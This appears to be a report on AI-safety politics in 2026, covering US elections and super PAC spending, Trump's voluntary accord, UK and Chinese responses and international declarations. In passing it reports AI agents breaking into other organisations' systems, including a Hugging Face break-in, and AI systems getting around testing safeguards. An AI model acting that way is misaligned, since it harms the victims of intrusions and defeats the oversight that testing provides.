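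Bernie Sanders went much further than most Democrats. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed banning superintelligence, which they defined broadly. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, so the proposal had no realistic chance of becoming law. It could still make a testing requirement look moderate, but it could also help opponents portray every AI rule as a step towards a ban. In Kansas, a group funded by the AI industry ran an advertisement warning that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate AI "for their benefit". Roger Marshall, the Republican senator the group supported, lost.

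### A "morally binding" accord

Trump offered AI companies a way to respond without a law. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

The "super intelligence" safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is one page long. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

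Public concern probably did influence this accord. The White House had dismissed the warnings as a hoax eight days earlier, and an accord let the president show he was doing something about them. The companies got a promise they could interpret for themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both could be right, since the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

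Biden obtained voluntary promises in July 2023 and followed them with binding reporting rules three months later. Trump's accord came after a much more alarming summer, but no binding rules have followed it so far. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Oversight by a company's own board would have to handle such concerns better than OpenAI's leaders reportedly did.

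### What the political committees bought

AI companies and investors also tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The often-quoted $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Public First, which Carson co-founded, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy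 the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of this, or 42%, was spent supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for the Democratic nomination in a safe New York City district. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at about $15 million from Public First to support him and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future to defeat him. Some of the ads against him attacked his past work at the data company Palantir instead of his AI bill.

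Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, finished second to Micah Lasher. Bores's defeat may not be a warning to other legislators who regulate AI, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and Leading the Future's opponents had outspent it by almost two to one.

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly on safe seats. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

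The results supported what he had said. The table uses figures from Stan and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), a race-by-race account by a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Candidate who benefited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
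| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Won the primary, lost the seat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques, Republican | Won the primary, lost the seat |
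| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against the incumbent | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |

Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so the table can't show that AI money repelled voters. The Republican Public First backed in Alabama lost too. The table does show that a few million dollars could not protect a candidate from a national swing. In South Carolina, the money may have helped the Democrat, Annie Andrews, because she nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

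Super PACs can make their record look better by backing candidates who are sure to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake boasted of a roughly 92% success rate. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The competitive races are a better guide to whether a legislator should fear such a group.

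The money may have influenced policy even where it failed to win elections. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores in June may have decided in September not to pursue AI legislation, and election results wouldn't show that. This deterrence should weaken now, since the largest network has a little over $20 million left and its biggest general election effort failed.

### What voters said mattered

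In NBC exit polls, voters were most concerned about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). AI was rarely the headline subject of the campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but they generally still voted for their own party. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win.

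On the same day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. This is the clearest case in 2026 of public opinion about AI deciding policy. People could vote on the question directly, without having to choose a legislator who also agreed with them about prices, war and health care, and a legislative speaker could not keep it off the ballot.

Few of these voters may have been thinking about extinction, since a data centre can also raise worries about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs. If enough communities refuse to host data centres, companies will find it harder to train larger models, and people who fear superintelligence will get a little of the delay they want. But a company can build in another state or country, and a local refusal does not make the models in existing data centres safer.

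### Whether slowing down lets China win

Trump's main argument against restraint is that the United States is leading China and must stay ahead. He wrote in the September post, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The argument assumes that the country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, that an American slowdown would shrink the lead, and that China would not slow down in return. Someone who accepts all three assumptions can take extinction risk seriously and still oppose a pause, because an authoritarian government might then build the same dangerous system with less care.

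The strength of this objection depends on how long the lead is and how much the rule would shorten it. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed speed limit would shorten the lead by about two months. A nine-month lead would still leave seven months, but a three-month lead would leave only one, and the objection would then be serious. Export controls on chips could preserve a larger lead, which is why Amodei wants them alongside the speed limit.

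Trump has not always treated the race with China as the overriding concern. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train advanced models, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. If the administration considers a two-month delay too dangerous, it should also worry that selling these chips could help China catch up.

Slower progress in American AI might also slow progress in China. Companies can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Chinese developers who learn from American systems will have less to copy if those systems improve more slowly. This would not hold back a Chinese company that makes its own discoveries.

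MIRI rejects the idea that a country can win a race to superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the first country to build one will lose control of it, whichever country that is. On this view the American and Chinese governments have a shared interest in an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in limiting nuclear weapons. But compliance is hard to check, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show which model it is training. A government that expects its rival to cheat also has a reason to cheat. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a pause that both countries can verify.

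The argument that regulation would let China win the AI race is weakest against the measures Congress has had a chance to pass. A company that reports a break-in within 72 hours, or lets an auditor read its logs, loses almost no time to a Chinese competitor. Better security might also help keep American models out of Chinese hands. Legislators who use this argument to reject incident reporting should explain to their voters how reporting would let China win.

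### Why quiet years produced laws and a loud one did not

California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025, when few voters put AI among their main concerns. In 2026 concern rose, AI agents attacked a company, and chief executives asked for limits, yet Congress passed no comparable law. This seems to support Barabas's finding that public opinion and policy are negatively related on issues that get a lot of attention.

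However, the comparison makes the quiet years look more favorable to legislation than they were. Democrats controlled the governments of both states, and their laws mainly required companies to publish plans and report accidents. In 2024, when AI was no more prominent, California's governor vetoed a bill that included audit and shutdown requirements. Whether a measure succeeded depended in large part on how much it demanded and who could block it.

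In September 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, but the economy and a war mattered more to their votes. A Republican congressman could reasonably expect to lose more support by defying Trump than by ignoring an AI bill. Voters' calls for action were also loud but hard to interpret, because they could mean a pause, fewer data centres or help for people who lose their jobs.

Industry money is a less complete explanation. Companies helped defeat SB 1047 and won concessions in the laws that followed, so lobbying clearly shaped the details. But in September some of the richest companies asked for restraint, and Congress still did not act. By then the election money had mostly been spent, and the two networks were working against each other.

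In 2026, what the president and the speaker of the House were willing to do mattered more than how many people were afraid of AI. Party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and Trump could veto any that passed. When the administration wanted to restrain a model in June, it did so within days, using powers it already had.

The timing made it easy for them to remain reluctant. Amodei's essay appeared 52 days before the election, when members of Congress wanted to be at home campaigning, and the Senate often takes longer than that over a minor bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. If the Hugging Face break-in had happened a year earlier, supporters of a law would at least have had time to write one and argue about it.

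Since the election, Congress has still not adopted a federal safety standard. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that recommends keeping Chinese AI models out of federal contract work, according to The Record. This fits the pattern of the autumn, when Republican leaders were more willing to act against Chinese AI than to restrict American companies.

Democrats will take over both chambers in January, and Smith thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests that investors also expect change. Matsusaka found that legislators mostly follow their own ideology, so replacing them may change policy more than years of persuasion. If so, AI policy could change in 2027 largely because voters were angry about the cost of living.

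Trump will still be president, and Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. That is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so many Republicans would have to join them. Democrats are more likely to attach safety rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign, or to offer to preempt some state laws if he accepts a federal standard. They can also hold hearings and demand documents without his consent, including the details of the testing framework that his administration has not made public.

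## How governments outside the United States responded

In 2023, Rishi Sunak set up a new public body and put in charge an investor who had just warned that AI might destroy humanity. A British prime minister whose party controls the House of Commons can create such a body within months. This is the clearest case of the elite route, although the warning explains less of what happened than it first seems to.

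### From an essay to an institute

On 13 April 2023, three weeks after the letter calling for a pause, the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups (*Ian Hogarth Says Slow Down in The Financial Times*, 2023). Hogarth wrote that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make people obsolete or wipe them out. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted AI companies to spend more on alignment research, cooperate instead of racing, and be open to government oversight.

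A LessWrong post titled *Financial Times* (2023) reported that this essay was briefly the most read story on the newspaper's website. The post's writer was pleased that the essay had appeared there rather than in *The New York Times*, because it would reach a smaller, more elite audience.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT |
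| 13 April | Hogarth's essay appears |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

Hogarth's essay almost certainly didn't raise the £100 million. The government had planned the taskforce before the essay was published, and it announced the money only 11 days later. The taskforce's original purpose was also quite different. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes a plan to build "sovereign" national capabilities and develop "safe and reliable" British models to rival ChatGPT. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for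 AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) likewise lists global competitiveness among the aims.

By June the main use of the same money had changed. The government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first, though it still mentioned "extraordinary opportunities". Hogarth went further in an appeal for staff, writing, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety" (quoted in *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*). The warnings of that spring seem to have redirected an existing budget, which may have mattered as much as creating a new one.

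Hogarth's essay was one of several warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May. When Sunak met the company heads later that month, their joint statement mentioned existential threats, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out six days later. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) quoted the extinction statement when it reported the appointment. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI, where it was already strong because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Voters had little influence on the government's response. More Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction that year, but nobody expected the subject to decide an election.

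The essay probably mattered most for Hogarth's own appointment, because the government could learn from it what he believed. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and Tech Monitor wrote that he would give up his AI interests. The phrase "God-like AI" did not disqualify him, which is mild evidence that religious language doesn't always make officials stop listening. He also used religious language against people promoting such AI. In the essay's ending, which the forum post *FT* reproduces, he wrote about his sister, who died of a brain tumour in 2015, and said he understood why people wanted to believe the "evangelists" of God-like AI.

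### What Bletchley produced

The taskforce's research was meant to prepare for the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not limit what companies could build.

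The summit's more lasting results were the institute and a scientific report on AI risks, which Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead. Japan and Canada later created similar institutes. The British institute recruited researchers who could test models as well as the companies' own staff could, including Geoffrey Irving, the future head of Resolution. Its work informs the government, but it depends on companies for access and has no legal power to stop a release, so companies can ignore what it finds.

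### From safety to security

The next big change came in February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris and made safety one topic among several, alongside jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. That was roughly 900 times what Britain had given its taskforce, although some of the investors would probably have built data centres in France anyway. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, with Britain complaining that the text offered too little on global governance and national security.

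Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of "safety". It also made the institute's work easier to defend at home, because security programmes are politically harder to cut than safety programmes.

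The institute's work changed less than its name, so campaigners who had treated the new name as a defeat were reacting mostly to the wording. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem that people who fear superintelligence consider most important.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

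- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute that Sunak founded had a direct part in this. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and a colleague had written to Burnham the day before. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their view that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend. At the time, he was dealing with a cyberattack on the department that pays state benefits, and he suspected that AI tools had made the attack possible. British concern about AI was already high a year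 earlier, so these advisers and events explain the timing better than public opinion does.

The letter also points to a problem with the compact. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, governments cannot honestly promise the first of the compact's four parts for more capable models. They could promise that companies will not build such models until somebody does. Burnham did not propose that, but the bill drafted by ControlAI would set that condition for superintelligence.

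Burnham's government added £500 million in its latest budget to an earlier £200 million. The new money also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so it is unclear how much will go to testing frontier models. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Britain still has no such law.

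### China, where voters cannot punish a government

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so voters can't remove them over an issue that has become prominent. They still care about public opinion, since angry citizens can threaten stability, and they influence opinion through state media and censorship. They also face less public fear of AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that the Chinese preference for safety rules is weak.

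Chinese readers have seen the American warnings. On 10 September, the *Global Times* reported on Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). But Beijing rejected the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Three days after the *Global Times* report, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He put threats to social stability, including deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention extinction. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

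Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more alarming essay under the name Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

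### Whether the Qiushi essay signals policy

There are some reasons to think it does. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was not one writer's slip. In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the website had already published 钟言's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which cited the estimate Hinton gave at a conference in Shanghai of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. The commentary also quoted a sceptic, but concluded that more and more people considered the risk real. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a group that brings governments together on AI safety, noted in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that the new version of the government's AI safety framework, published in September, names loss of control.

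The proposals in the November essay are much milder than its warning, which takes up one sentence after passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The writer wants laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but does not suggest slowing its development. Because governments distrust one another, the writer recommends that they first cooperate on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperating on flood forecasts may build trust, but it won't help governments detect a model escaping control. Miailhe proposed a more relevant start, with China and the United States monitoring AI incidents and reporting them to each other.

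Both *Qiushi* texts also criticise other countries. The July commentary blames the Hugging Face break-in on America's weak attention to safety, and the November essay attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. A warning about survival supports China's case for global rules in which it has a large say. The November essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and may have been preparation for that meeting. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting gives little detail.

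Sheehan said in interviews for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Xi expects AI to improve a huge number of industries, while Americans fit every development into a story about artificial general intelligence. If Sheehan is right, one sentence in a journal is unlikely to have changed China's main policy of spreading AI through the economy.

China's planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. China's record gives mixed evidence that it will follow through. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it with vaguer wording in 2025. But China can regulate quickly when its leaders care about a danger. Binding rules on chatbots, mainly about what they tell people, took effect in August 2023, less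 than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. A rule requiring Chinese companies to test models for loss of control before release would be far better evidence of a change in policy than another essay.

### The calls for international control

According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic reached 170 million views in the week of 8 September 2026. On 21 September, a group of governments published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

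The leaders organised much of this by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes Norway's prime minister as saying that Canada's prime minister replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." The published text (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026, on the Finnish president's website) mentions AI systems that got around testing safeguards. The leaders therefore acted after both a wave of warnings and a real incident, and nobody can say which mattered more.

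The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Macron hosted the meeting, and his office published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. Neither list includes Google, Meta, China or the United States.

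The signers of the Paris Call promised common methods for evaluating models, shared alerts about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised that they would be able to shut down their models, even during training. The declaration has no deadlines and no agreed level of risk at which anyone must stop. The September call had asked for mandatory testing, but in Paris the companies agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company can decide that evaluation isn't appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

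At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. But Guterres's term ends on 31 December, as Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

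Guterres has institutions to build on. The next day he told the Security Council to use the UN's scientific panel on AI, which gives all countries the same evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The General Assembly created both in 2025, before the recent alarm, and neither can give orders to a company. Many governments also want something different from the process. In Barbados, participants asked for shared pools of AI chips for poorer countries and stronger control of frontier models. Industry is divided too. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

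### Why some warnings produced an institution and others a declaration

| Response | What it has produced | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, 2023 | £100 million and a permanent institute | Nobody |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | A declaration and a scientific report | Nobody |
| Paris summit, 2025 | €109 billion in investment pledges and a declaration | Nobody |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | No known money, institution or rule | Nobody |
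| Paris Call, November 2026 | Promises without dates | Signers, but with no penalty |
| Guterres's request, November 2026 | A proposed deadline of late 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | A goal for the 2027 G20 | Nobody yet |

Sunak could create an institute in Britain because he needed nobody else's consent. He already had a taskforce and £100 million, he put someone who believed the warnings in charge of them, and he imposed no costs on the companies. Every signatory must agree to a declaration, including companies that would have to pay for stricter rules, so its wording tends to be what the most reluctant signatory will accept. The G20, which includes the United States and China, also works by consensus.

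The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on AI companies. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and policing rather than out of fear of superintelligence. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the spread of ChatGPT made those duties much harder to leave out. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The warnings of 2023 came when the bill was already under negotiation, much as Hogarth's came when the British government already had a budget in place.

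It is too early to call the declarations of 2026 failures. The institute came almost seven months after Hogarth's essay, and the September call is less than three months old. Burnham has said that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Companies could then say which tests they accept, and governments which ones they are prepared to require by law.
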